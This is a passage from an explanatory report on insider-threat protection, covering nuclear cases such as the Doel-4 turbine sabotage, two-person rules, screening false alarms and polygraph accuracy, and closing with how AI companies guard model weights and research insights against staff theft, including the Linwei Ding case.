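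The IAEA's protection for people who report themselves or others in good faith also covers anyone who takes part in an inquiry. It does not explicitly cover someone who complains about faulty equipment and is then given a fitness check, as happened to Regino Diaz-Robainas, an engineer at Florida Power & Light. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Decision and Remand Order* (1996) sets out the evidence.

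In 1990 and 1991 Diaz-Robainas clashed with his supervisor over safety projects at the Turkey Point nuclear plant. In one dispute, he wanted to replace transmitters that were supposed to detect a drop in pressure in an accident, while the supervisor pressed for alternatives, including doing nothing. The company eventually replaced the transmitters. After a poor appraisal in February 1991, Diaz-Robainas complained of retaliation to John Hosmer, the director of nuclear engineering.

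In early July the head of the nuclear division asked managers which other employees might attract bad publicity or the NRC's attention, and Hosmer named Diaz-Robainas. On 26 July Diaz-Robainas threatened to go to the *Miami Herald* unless his lawyer could attend his next appraisal. Hosmer decided "on the spot" to question his fitness for duty, and four days later ordered him to have a psychological evaluation. When Diaz-Robainas missed the appointment, Hosmer withdrew his access badge. On 19 August Diaz-Robainas refused a second appointment, and Hosmer fired him.

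An administrative law judge recommended dismissing Diaz-Robainas's complaint, but the Secretary of Labor overruled the judge in January 1996 and found that the order was purely retaliatory. Hosmer had said he feared sabotage, but there was no evidence that Diaz-Robainas had given anyone reason to fear it. Hosmer had observed him in person only twice that year. He did not consult the engineer's direct supervisor at the time, Basil Pagnozzi, who saw Diaz-Robainas almost daily, had training in recognising psychological problems and had never doubted his fitness.

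The Secretary did not accept all of the engineer's claims. The company had valid reasons to criticize his work in July, and he had told managers that he was under stress. A referral can therefore be retaliatory even when the employee shows some genuine warning signs. Refusing the evaluation was risky, because the company would have won if he had failed to prove its motive. The Secretary noted that attending and complaining afterwards might have been more prudent.

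The Secretary ordered the company to offer Diaz-Robainas his job back, with back pay, interest and legal costs. In July 1996 the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* proposed a fine of $100,000, then the legal maximum for a single violation. The company had still not reinstated him, and the NRC let the company defer payment while it appealed. The case ended in a settlement, approved on 4 November 1996 according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Whistleblower Decisions*, more than five years after he lost his job. In a later retaliation case against the same company, which was not about vetting, NRC (2019) proposed a $232,000 fine after a contract worker who had raised a safety concern lost an assignment.

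Florida Power & Light denied retaliating against Diaz-Robainas and warned that the ruling would make managers reluctant to question anyone's fitness. The NRC replied that operators could meet their duties through programmes run for safety reasons. The company's worry was still reasonable, because a manager may see real signs of illness in an employee who has complained about the manager.

An operator can protect both people by having an official outside the manager's chain of command decide on the referral. The official would first check for any recent safety complaint and speak to the colleagues who see the person referred most often. In Diaz-Robainas's case, the official would have started with Pagnozzi.

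## Limiting what one trusted person can do

Vetting and observation work only if a person shows some sign of being a risk. Nuclear practice assumes that some insider adversaries will show no sign, or will show one that nobody acts on. In its 2020 guide on insiders, the IAEA therefore asks operators to limit the access, authority and knowledge of people who have passed every check. Even emergency plans should allow for the possibility that a responder is the adversary.

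These limits also protect honest staff, because criminals have less reason to threaten someone who cannot release nuclear material alone.

### The sabotage of Doel-4

On 5 August 2014 someone at the Doel-4 reactor near Antwerp opened a valve by hand and drained the oil that lubricated the steam turbine. The valve was there to let staff quickly empty all 65,000 litres into an emergency tank if there was a fire, but there was no fire and nobody had ordered it opened. The saboteur also turned round the sign showing the valve's position, so that it still read "closed", according to BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster.

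According to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, the oil drained away in 37 minutes, or about 1,750 litres a minute. When an alarm went off, too much oil had already gone for staff to stop the turbine in time. The 1,700-tonne machine seized and the plant shut down automatically. The turbine is outside the nuclear part of the plant, and the reactor was unharmed.

The repair cost about €30 million, according to AFP's *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014), and the reactor did not restart until 19 December. The lost electricity cost more. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reported that Electrabel, the operator, could lose €40 million a month, which would come to about €180 million over the four-and-a-half-month shutdown. BRF later gave a lower total of just under €140 million for the repair and shutdown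 combined.

Investigators concluded that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. That left too many suspects; one member of parliament put the number of people with access at about 60. The plant had not matched badge permissions closely to each person's job, and no camera covered the valve. A witness's description of an unknown white man in dark clothing and glasses or safety goggles did little to narrow the list. The investigation ended after seven years without charges.

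The motive is unknown too. Investigators considered terrorism, but nobody claimed responsibility, and the two Doel workers who went to Syria had left in 2012. An employee with a grudge could also have done the same damage. BRF also reports two attempts to sabotage pumps in the weeks before. Managers might have realized from these attempts that someone was tampering with equipment, but the attempts did not show who it was.

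### How Belgium responded

Jan Bens, then head of the Belgian nuclear regulator, explained the response to members of parliament (Dierick, 2015, *État des lieux de la sécurité des centrales nucléaires belges*). He said prosecutors wanted to convict the culprit, while the regulator wanted to prevent a repeat, whoever was responsible. He acknowledged that screening staff every five years cannot detect someone who becomes a threat between checks.

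Belgium's nuclear power plants therefore installed more cameras and a new badge system, and Doel let fewer people into the area where the sabotage had happened. The plants also extended the two-person rule from some sensitive operations to all of them. NTI reports that Belgium also used a three-person rule more widely. Bens said that some further measures would stay secret.

Bens said the measures had to keep the plant secure even if nobody identified the saboteur, because other people could commit sabotage too. Jean-Marc Nollet, a Green member of parliament, answered that the plant could not be fully secure until investigators had also identified the culprit. Both had a point, since the saboteur may still have been on the staff when the reactor restarted, but catching that person would not have protected the turbine from another saboteur.

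The new measures would have made the sabotage much harder. With a second person present, the saboteur would have needed an accomplice or faced a witness. A camera on the valve might have shown who opened it, and stricter badge permissions would have left fewer suspects. None of these measures requires working out in advance which of 60 people is dangerous. Such sabotage was already rare, so it is hard to tell whether the measures have prevented any since.

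### What each measure covers and costs

| Measure | Failure of vetting it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | An adversary has passed every check and shows no warning signs | Twice the staff time, and more radiation exposure in some areas |
| Dividing areas, duties, time and information | Someone changes after being cleared | Slower work, and staff who may not see how a whole system fits together |
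| Least privilege on computers | Checks were too light for what an account can do | Waiting for permissions, which could be dangerous in an emergency |
| Material accounting | Nobody suspects that a theft is taking place | Time for measurements and stocktaking |
| Access logs | Something has happened, but there is no suspect | Staff time to review them, and some loss of privacy |
| Removing access at departure | Monitoring ends when the person leaves | New codes for everyone else, and hurried handovers |

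### When a second person adds protection

The IAEA recommends constant surveillance whenever anyone is in an inner area, where the material most useful for a bomb is kept, and gives the two-person rule as one way to achieve it. The rule works only under certain conditions:

- Both people have authorization to be there and know the work well enough to recognise a wrong step.
- Each has a clear view of the other and of the material.
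- Either can raise the alarm in time for others to stop a theft.
- They have not become complacent, for example through long friendship.

Two people can be on the roster for a room without watching each other's work. If one technician fills in forms behind a shelf while the other handles the material, the one filling in forms provides little more than a signature. Periodic checks on how pairs actually work are therefore as important as the two-person rule itself.

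To prevent complacency, the IAEA wants managers to rotate pairs whenever possible. This is difficult on small shifts. Four qualified technicians can form six different pairs, but if one is ill, the number falls to three.

The rule can also make work less safe. Bens told parliament that extending it exposed staff to more radiation, and that the regulator would review which operations needed it. Electrabel describes a narrower rule, under which nobody may enter certain areas alone. Where radiation is high, a qualified colleague could watch by camera and raise the alarm without receiving a dose, but could not physically intervene.

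Requiring two people can also slow the response to an emergency. If the Doel valve had required two people, staff might have taken longer to drain the oil in a fire. The IAEA asks operators to resolve such conflicts between safety and security by keeping the overall risk to workers and the public as low as possible while maintaining sufficient security. An alarm that sounds as soon as anyone opens the valve would not delay firefighting. A lock might delay it, and may not have been enough to protect the valve, since PBS's *Brussels attacks renew concerns over global nuclear security* describes the valve as locked.

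### Dividing areas, duties, time and information

Dividing up access makes it unlikely that one insider has everything needed for a malicious act. An insider who attempts one then has to go beyond their normal work, which gives other people a better chance of noticing.

No one person should be able to reach all the equipment they would need to disable to sabotage the facility. For instance, a technician who maintains a pump should not also have access to its backup. The IAEA also suggests storing spare parts for vital equipment away from that equipment, so that one person cannot easily destroy both a part and its replacement.

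A written procedure should specify who may take nuclear material out of a vault, when they may do so, and who authorizes and records the removal. A different person should do each of these three tasks. Smirnov both issued the uranium and kept its accounts, so nobody else had records to check his against.

An operator can set each badge to work only during its holder's shifts. The operator then needs a way to admit someone called in for an urgent repair, and should record and review each use of that exception.

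**Information.** Staff should see only the parts of a security plan they need. But engineers who know only their own system may miss a dangerous interaction with another, so safety reviewers need a broader view. There will be few of these reviewers, and they should undergo more thorough checks.

Standard procedures and a schedule of approved work make these divisions more effective. If the schedule shows no work on a pump today, a colleague who sees someone opening it has a reason to ask why.

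### Least privilege on computer systems

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its holder needs. Limiting permissions matters more than limiting which doors a person can open, because someone with a powerful account may be able to damage several separate systems at once without going near them. The IAEA advises operators not to allow remote access to critical systems, such as those relevant to safety.

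Someone still has to manage the permissions, and an administrator who can grant any permission can bypass the whole scheme. An operator can apply the two-person rule to software by requiring a second administrator to read important changes before approving them. The operator can also keep the records where neither administrator can alter them.

If permissions take days to arrive, staff will borrow a colleague's login, which gives them access they should not have and makes the records misleading. An operator can avoid much of this by granting temporary permissions quickly and having them expire automatically.

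### Counting material and recording access

Material accounting tracks the type, quantity and location of nuclear material. Staff compare the records with measurements and physical inventories, and investigate any difference. These checks can reveal a theft even if nobody suspected the thief, but they do not help against sabotage like that at Doel, where nothing left the plant. An insider might also add extra material to an authorized shipment, so the IAEA recommends measuring the material and checking the documents, with two people present while the shipment is prepared.

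Access logs help investigators identify who was responsible for an incident. The IAEA recommends recording every entry and attempted entry to sensitive areas and computer systems, and warns that an insider who isn't identified at the time may be hard to identify later. If 60 people are allowed into an area but a reliable log shows that only five entered on the morning of an incident, investigators can question those five and largely rule out the other 55. The log is much less useful if people hold doors open for each other or share badges.

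### Removing access when someone leaves

An operator stops observing people when they leave, and a dismissed employee may have a new grievance. The IAEA therefore recommends cancelling physical and computer access when a job or contract ends, and changing any passwords, encryption keys and access codes the person knew. The same applies when someone moves to another post and no longer needs their old access.

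Shared codes make it harder to remove one person's access. If 40 people use one door code, each departure means the other 39 must learn a new one, and managers will be tempted to put off the change. Individual badges and accounts can be cancelled one at a time. In a hostile dismissal, the operator should cancel access during the meeting where the person is told. A retiring employee can normally keep access until the end of their last shift, which leaves time for a proper handover.

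### Collusion

Most of these measures depend on an adversary acting alone. Two insiders who cooperate can combine their access and knowledge, and if they make up a two-person team, neither will report the other.

Collusion is hard to plan for because so many combinations of staff are possible. A plant with 500 staff has 124,750 possible pairs and more than 20 million possible groups of three. The IAEA suggests operators evaluate the measures that make collusion difficult, such as divided access and surveillance, instead of writing a scenario for every combination.

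Unpredictable pairing is one of the best defences. If one employee in 1,000 were an insider adversary, a randomly chosen pair would both be adversaries about one time in a million. This calculation does not hold if staff choose their own partners or if one adversary has recruited the other. Managers should therefore choose the pairs, preferably from different teams. Recruiting a colleague is risky for an adversary because the colleague may report the approach.

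A three-person rule means that two colluding insiders still face an honest witness. It also requires 50% more people than a two-person rule, so it makes sense only for the few tasks where collusion could do the most harm.

### Slow theft

Slow theft is hard to detect through material accounting because no measurement is exact, and each small loss can pass for measurement error or normal waste. The IAEA wants operators to detect such a theft before the thief has accumulated a target quantity, on or off the site.

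Looking at losses over time helps because random measurement errors should sometimes show too much material and sometimes too little. A long run of small losses therefore needs an explanation, even if each one is within the permitted limit. Some processes do lose material steadily, so staff should measure the scrap and residues instead of writing off a standard percentage.

Repeated removals also give a plant more chances to catch the thief. If each exit search had an independent 5 per cent chance of detecting a removal, the plant would have a 72 per cent chance of detecting at least one of 25 removals. Repeating a search adds nothing if every search has the same blind spot, so operators should vary the searches and combine them with radiation detectors and unannounced inventories.

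## Testing whether the checks work

An operator cannot judge its checks by counting the insider adversaries they catch, because most plants will never have any. If two in every 10,000 nuclear workers were insider adversaries, about nine in ten plants with 500 staff would have none, regardless of how well they screened people. The absence of insider attacks at a plant therefore doesn't show that its programme is good, since there may have been nobody to catch.

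### False alarms when adversaries are rare

Suppose an operator checks 10,000 staff, two of whom are insider adversaries. The check catches 80 per cent of adversaries and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest staff. On average it will flag 1.6 adversaries and about 500 honest people, so fewer than one in 300 people flagged will be an adversary.

The operator could give everyone it flagged a second check of the same quality. If the two checks were fully independent, about 1.3 adversaries and 25 honest people would fail both. The second check would remove 95 per cent of the false alarms but raise the chance of missing an adversary from 20 to 36 per cent. The operator could instead give both checks to everyone and investigate anyone who fails either.

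| Rule for flagging someone | Adversaries flagged | Adversaries missed | Honest staff flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a single check | 1.6 | 0.4 | 500 |
| Fails both of two independent checks | 1.3 | 0.7 | 25 |
| Fails either of two independent checks | 1.9 | 0.1 | 975 |

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of lie detectors, compares these rules with medical practice. Doctors often require several positive results before acting on a diagnosis and several negative ones before ruling it out.

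Checks are seldom independent in practice. One event, such as a divorce, can make the same honest person fail several of them. If 40 per cent of the 500 honest people flagged by the first check also failed the second, 200 false alarms would remain, instead of the 25 expected if the checks were independent. An adversary can also pass several checks for the same reason, since someone who hides a foreign contact on a questionnaire will probably hide it in the interview too. Assessors increase the overlap when they know the earlier result and look for something to confirm it. An operator can reduce it by using different sources for each check and not telling the second assessor what the first one found.

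The harm from false alarms depends on the follow-up each one requires. If an official can clear each person in ten minutes by comparing two records, 500 false alarms take about 83 hours. If each one leads to a 20-hour inquiry, they take 10,000 hours, and 500 honest people come under suspicion.

False alarms can also make staff stop responding. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and hammered on the wall of a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. According to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them.

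### How accurate polygraph tests are

A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses the recording to judge whether the person is lying. The IAEA's draft scheme includes polygraph tests only for people with the most sensitive access.

The National Research Council calculated what would happen if 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, took a polygraph test. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The examiner can catch more spies by setting a stricter threshold, but more honest employees will then fail the test.

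| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Honest employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the strict threshold, about 200 honest employees fail for every spy caught. This ratio is better than in the earlier example because the Council assumed five times as many adversaries, even though this test wrongly flags 16 per cent of honest people instead of 5 per cent. With only two spies among the 10,000, the ratio would be about 1,000 to one.

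The lenient threshold classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9 per cent of employees and catch no spies. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a screening test, and an operator should ask what share of adversaries the test catches and what share of honest staff it flags.

The base rate also explains why a test might help the police but not a personnel department. In another of the National Research Council's examples, a less accurate test catches half of all liars. Someone who fails it has an 81 per cent chance of being guilty if half the people tested are guilty, but only a 0.4 per cent chance if one in 1,000 is.

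Actual polygraph screening is probably less accurate than the table assumes. The Council estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of specific incidents, usually mock crimes. A screening question about whether someone has ever revealed secrets to an unauthorized person is much vaguer than one about whether they took a file home yesterday, and an honest person may worry about a remark to a spouse. People can also learn to alter their responses. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraph tests.

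The Council concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening" by federal agencies. If agencies used it at all, a failed test should only prompt further investigation. Following up a failed polygraph is harder than following up a crude medical test, because doctors often have a more accurate test to use next and no such test existed for lying.

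In 2019, the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed newer polygraph research and found that its quality had changed little and that the Council's conclusions still stood. Both are long-standing critics of the most common polygraph method.

The US Energy Department cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006 and 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. This was a change of policy and does not show that the test had become more accurate. Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms, but the number of false alarms per spy falls only if spies are more common in the smaller group.

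### What the insider share of known thefts means

Writers on nuclear security often justify insider programmes by saying that insiders took part in almost every known theft. *Security Self-Assessment Toolkit for Nuclear Materials Facilities* (Noonan, Baweja and colleagues, 2021) attributes "all documented cases" of nuclear theft to insiders or people they helped. In their 2025 review of AI tools, Baweja and colleagues write "virtually all" and limit the claim to thefts whose circumstances are known. NTI says nearly all, but includes sabotage as well as theft.

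Bunn and Sagan write in their 2014 guide that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They list no cases and give no source for the claim. It may be slightly older than the guide, which draws on a paper that Sagan presented in 2013. Noonan and colleagues cite a 2016 publication by Bunn and Sagan for the same claim.

Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders were also behind the remaining thefts, because the stolen material was in bulk form and nobody had noticed it was missing. This is plausible, but the phrase "all documented cases" presents the inference as fact.

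The claim is a good reason to protect material from people with authorised access, but it does not show how common insider adversaries are. If insiders had committed all 20 known thefts, and 200,000 people had worked with the material, 99.99 per cent of those people might never have stolen anything. Known thefts are also an incomplete sample. Police found Smirnov by accident, and a more careful or luckier thief would not be in the record.

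The claim also does not show that outsiders are harmless, since fences and guards may be why so few have succeeded. It cannot show that vetting prevents theft either, because it does not specify whether the thieves had passed a thorough check, a poor one or none.

### Koeberg and other failures

Individual cases can show how a defence fails, even when there are too few to show how often. The most spectacular case of nuclear sabotage that Bunn and Sagan mention took place in 1982 at Koeberg, a South African nuclear power plant that had not yet begun operating. Rodney Wilkinson, a white South African, had worked at the site and taken copies of its plans to the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement fighting white minority rule. The site then hired him again, and he worked with the ANC to detonate explosives on the steel head of a reactor's pressure vessel.

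Bunn and Sagan suggest that the bombing was meant to send a message to management and not to spread radioactivity. Their claim about radioactivity is convincing, because the reactor had not started. But wanting to send management a message fits a worker with a grudge better than someone acting for a political movement.

Vetting officers who expected the ANC's supporters to be black might easily have overlooked Wilkinson, a white sportsman. Bunn and Sagan warn of this halo effect, in which managers assume that someone they like or admire must be trustworthy. A search at the gate or a second person beside the reactor could have stopped him without anyone having to guess his politics.

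The current American proposal to start the full access programme at new reactors only when workers load the first fuel would leave a period before then in which someone could do what Wilkinson did. Such an attack would probably release no radiation, but it could be very expensive.

Bunn and Sagan mention Koeberg only in their introduction and take most of their ten lessons from other cases, many outside the nuclear industry. In each lesson, they warn against a common assumption.

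| Assumption | Case against it |
|---|---|
| Our own people are loyal | Two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984. She had refused to move Sikh guards away from her after a crackdown on Sikh separatists. |
| Colleagues will report obvious warnings | Sharif Mobley, later arrested in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda, worked at five American nuclear plants from 2002 to 2008. He told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came, and apparently none of them reported it. |
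| Two trusted people will not both help a thief | In 2004 robbers in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two bank managers, whose cooperation was needed to open the vault, and took £26 million. |
| An unbroken seal proves that nobody has opened a container | Researchers defeated all 120 types of seal they tested, in about five minutes on average. |
| Staff keep security equipment switched on | A Russian nuclear institute turned off its more sensitive radiation detector every Thursday, because work in the next building set it off. |

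Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because something had gone wrong, and did not compare them with similar organizations that made the same assumptions and came to no harm. The cases therefore cannot show how much each mistake raises the risk, but they are enough to disprove the assumptions. One kidnapping shows that two honest managers can be forced to cooperate, so a plant that relies on a two-person rule should prepare for that.

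More cases would help test whether the checks work. Bunn and Sagan point out that nuclear plants routinely analyse safety incidents and share the lessons through international bodies, but that nothing comparable existed for security in 2014. They propose that States analyse security incidents in depth and share as much as secrecy allows.

### Testing the parts of a programme

Insider attacks are rare, but assessors ring referees, guards search bags and staff report concerns every week, so an operator can measure how often these steps fail. The results can be evidence of compliance (staff do what the procedure requires), detection (the procedure finds the person or act it is meant to find) or deterrence (someone who would have acted decides not to). Even if staff follow every procedure, the programme may still detect nothing.

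| Test | Compliance | Detection | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of decisions | Shows whether assessors followed the procedure | Shows whether they notice errors planted in test files | No evidence |
| Exercise | Shows whether staff follow the procedure under pressure | Shows how often and how quickly they notice a simulated act | Little evidence |
| Self-assessment | Shows what managers believe is in place | No evidence | No evidence |
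| Security culture survey | Shows what staff say they do | Little evidence | Shows whether staff expect an adversary to be caught |
| IAEA peer review | Shows how far a country follows the guidance | Little evidence | No evidence |

In a **random audit**, an auditor picks closed files at random, including ones that ended in approval, and repeats part of the work, for example by ringing the referees again. If 2 per cent of files contain an invented reference, a sample of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance. The auditor can also ask two officials to decide the same cases separately and count how often they disagree.

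An audit that only confirms the paperwork exists is much less useful. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army major, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors for years, but Bunn and Sagan report that every one of his official evaluations was positive. Counterterrorism officials looking into his emails read those evaluations and spoke to none of his colleagues. An auditor who relied on the evaluations alone would have found the paperwork complete and seen no sign of a problem.

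**Exercises.** In its 2020 guide, the IAEA recommends building exercises around scenarios. Planners choose a target and an insider with particular access, authority and knowledge. They list each step the insider would have to take, the defences the insider would meet and how the insider might get round them. They then estimate the chance of detecting and stopping the act in time, and compare it with a standard that the competent authority has usually set in advance. If the defences fall short, the operator improves them and repeats the evaluation. The IAEA also recommends that planners consider evacuations, because an emergency may give an insider the chance to finish a theft.

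These estimates are more reliable for alarms and guards than for vetting. The IAEA says preventive measures are "difficult to evaluate quantitatively" and recommends testing whether procedures are adequate and employees follow them.

The estimates also need to be checked with real trials. Bunn and Sagan describe a company that supplied a test sample and was confident its radiation detector would find it. A security expert carried the sample through undetected in three attempts out of five. This disproves the company's claim, but with only five attempts, the detector's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent.

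People who benefit from a good result should not run the test. In 2004 the US Energy Department's inspector general found that the contractor guarding Y-12 had cheated in exercises for years. Managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target, and participants said that guards had disabled the sensors that recorded simulated hits on them. The contractor had received top scores and $2.2 million in bonuses.

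Realistic tests of insider measures are also difficult because an employee who pretends to steal something could alarm an armed guard or disrupt safety equipment. A safer test is to have a volunteer try a door they are not authorized to open, well away from anything vital, and see whether anyone reports it. Supervisors can tell staff in general terms that such tests take place, so they do not feel tricked.

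Operators can assess their own programmes with Noonan and colleagues' toolkit, which has four phases: collecting documents, assessing the programme, reviewing the results and deciding what to change. It covers eight subjects, including personnel security, computer security and the legal framework, and rates an organization's capacity in each as low, developing, intermediate or exemplary. This is an easy way to find a missing procedure. But managers are assessing their own work, and an "exemplary" rating describes how well organized the programme is rather than how many adversaries it would catch.

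**Security culture surveys** ask staff whether they take threats seriously, follow the rules and feel able to report a concern. People tend to give the answer their employer wants, so the results are more useful when an operator can compare them with how staff behave. Suppose 60 staff say anonymously that they saw something worrying last year, but the security office received only six reports. Some of the 60 may have seen the same incident, but the gap suggests that many concerns went unreported.

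**IAEA peer reviews.** On an advisory mission, a team of foreign experts compares a country's laws and the security of selected sites with the treaty and the IAEA's guidance, and recommends improvements. The experts have no stake in the site's reputation and may notice weaknesses that local staff no longer see. However, the country invites them and decides whether to publish their report. A favourable review is good evidence that a country follows international guidance, but following the guidance is only useful if the guidance works.

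### The Oak Ridge guide for research reactors

Much of the official advice on evaluation is about checking whether a programme exists. *Capability Building Progression of an Insider Threat Mitigation Program* (Coates, Bultz and colleagues, 2025) is a guide for research reactors, written at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. It lists the capabilities that any such site should consider, under headings such as personnel security, nuclear material accounting and continuous improvement. It does not follow one reactor's progress, although its full title refers to "an International Research Reactor".

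The guide usefully explains why these sites need special attention. Research reactors are often at universities, where students and visiting scientists come and go, and some use uranium enriched to as much as 93 per cent. Over 70 per cent of research reactors are more than 30 years old. At all but the largest, a single employee often handles security alongside other duties, and the operating team may have two or three people.

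Coates and colleagues recommend measuring response times and whether staff follow procedures, but their main text reports no such measurements. It also gives no figures for how many warning signs staff noticed or how many false alarms they raised, and no evidence on whether any site improved after adopting the advice. An operator can use the guide to find gaps in its programme, but not to estimate how much safer filling them would make the site.

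Some of the capabilities would also be hard to fail, since almost any manager could claim to understand the importance of an insider programme. Others are easy to test. The guide recommends a way for staff to signal that someone is coercing them, so a site could run a drill and time how long help takes to arrive. It also recommends an anonymous way to report concerns, so an auditor could submit a test report and see who acts on it. At a reactor with three operators, the auditor would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from another university's reactor.

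### Looking for evidence of deterrence

Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure, because someone who decides against a theft leaves no record of it. American reactors have a low rate of positive drug tests, for example, but that may be because random testing deters drug use or because few staff would use drugs anyway.

The National Research Council found the same difficulty with polygraphs. Many anecdotes describe people confessing during a test, but the Council found no direct scientific evidence of how useful the tests are for getting confessions. It also found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one. If they don't, any benefit in getting confessions comes from what people believe about the test, not from its accuracy.

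An operator with several sites could get better evidence by introducing a measure at some of them first. For example, it could begin unannounced exit searches at half its sites, chosen at random, and compare how often staff in the two groups share badges or take equipment home. The result would show whether searches deter minor rule-breaking, which is common enough to count, but someone planning to steal plutonium might respond differently.

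Testing can weaken deterrence if staff learn the results. The Council notes that a polygraph programme would deter people less if it became widely known that nobody failed. Similarly, an operator may encourage a thief by telling all its staff that exit searches miss half of what they are meant to find. But if it hides the figure from its managers, they may trust the searches too much and relax other precautions. The operator should give the detailed results to the regulator and to the managers who can fix the problem, and tell other staff only that the tests take place.

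## How AI companies vet and monitor staff now

AI companies also employ people who could use their access to do great harm. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, expanded recruitment of insider-risk investigators, including former intelligence officers. Since 2024, prosecutors have criminally charged an engineer at Google and another at OpenAI. The companies publish far less than nuclear regulators do about whom they check and how.

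### What an insider could take or damage

An AI company's most valuable files are its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. RAND, an American research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids those costs and can run the stolen model without the company's restrictions or monitoring.

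The weights of leading models take up terabytes, which makes them harder to steal unnoticed. A two-terabyte file would take about nine days to upload at 20 megabits a second, so a company that watches its outgoing traffic has a good chance of spotting the theft. But portable drives can hold a file that size, so the company has to control them too.

Research insights are much easier to carry out of the building. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, defines them as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some take only a few sentences to explain, so an employee can memorise one or accidentally reveal it at a party. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year's worth of stolen insights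 could cut a rival's computing needs by almost two-thirds, though the rival would still need the computers and engineers to use them.

Training code and the designs of the computer systems that run it are larger than a single insight but much smaller than the weights. An insider could also sabotage a company's safety and monitoring systems, for example by weakening the filters that stop a model from helping to build weapons, falsifying a safety test or switching off the logs that would reveal a theft. Both RAND reports focus on theft and leave out most sabotage, so a company that followed only their advice could neglect the kind of sabotage that shut down Doel-4.

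### RAND's five security levels

RAND describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Its 2024 report applies these levels to model weights, and its 2026 report applies them to insights. The table shows the main personnel measures that the 2026 report adds.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Personnel measures added for insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | None |
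| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Security training, exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers, and sharing of sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that flags unusual computer use, and separate confidentiality agreements for each area of secret research |
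| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Closer surveillance of staff, reporting of relationships, strict travel rules, review of publications, compulsory holidays, job rotation, and checks on people leaving secure areas |
| 5 | 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, travel restrictions, and living quarters on site |

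A company protecting its insights must also secure its weights to a suitable level. Weights are files, so it can do much of this by limiting what staff can copy. The 2024 report recommends keeping weights only on servers, never on laptops, from level 2 onward. At level 3, it also recommends interfaces that let people use the weights without reading them in full.

Many level 4 measures resemble nuclear practice. Compulsory holidays, for instance, can expose someone whose wrongdoing depends on being at work every day. The 2026 report's overview of the levels does not mention financial or medical checks, although a government clearance at level 5 would involve the financial questions in Guideline F.

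Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that even at level 4, agents planted by a foreign state are hard to detect, so they recommend dividing research into compartments that no single employee can combine. They also warn that an AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could reveal one compartment's secrets to staff in another. A company therefore has to limit what its AI tools can read as well as what its staff can.

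These recommendations rest mainly on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the first report, only two of them specialists in insider threats, and consulted 20 for the second. The second group considered bribery, extortion, planted job applicants and similar methods highly feasible for attackers at every level, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity. RAND does not say which security level a company should choose.

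### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

The clearest case of insider theft at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages about Google's AI technology from the company's network to a personal Google cloud account. While at Google, he secretly negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

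Ding was arrested in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the trade-secret conviction. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing the remaining conviction.

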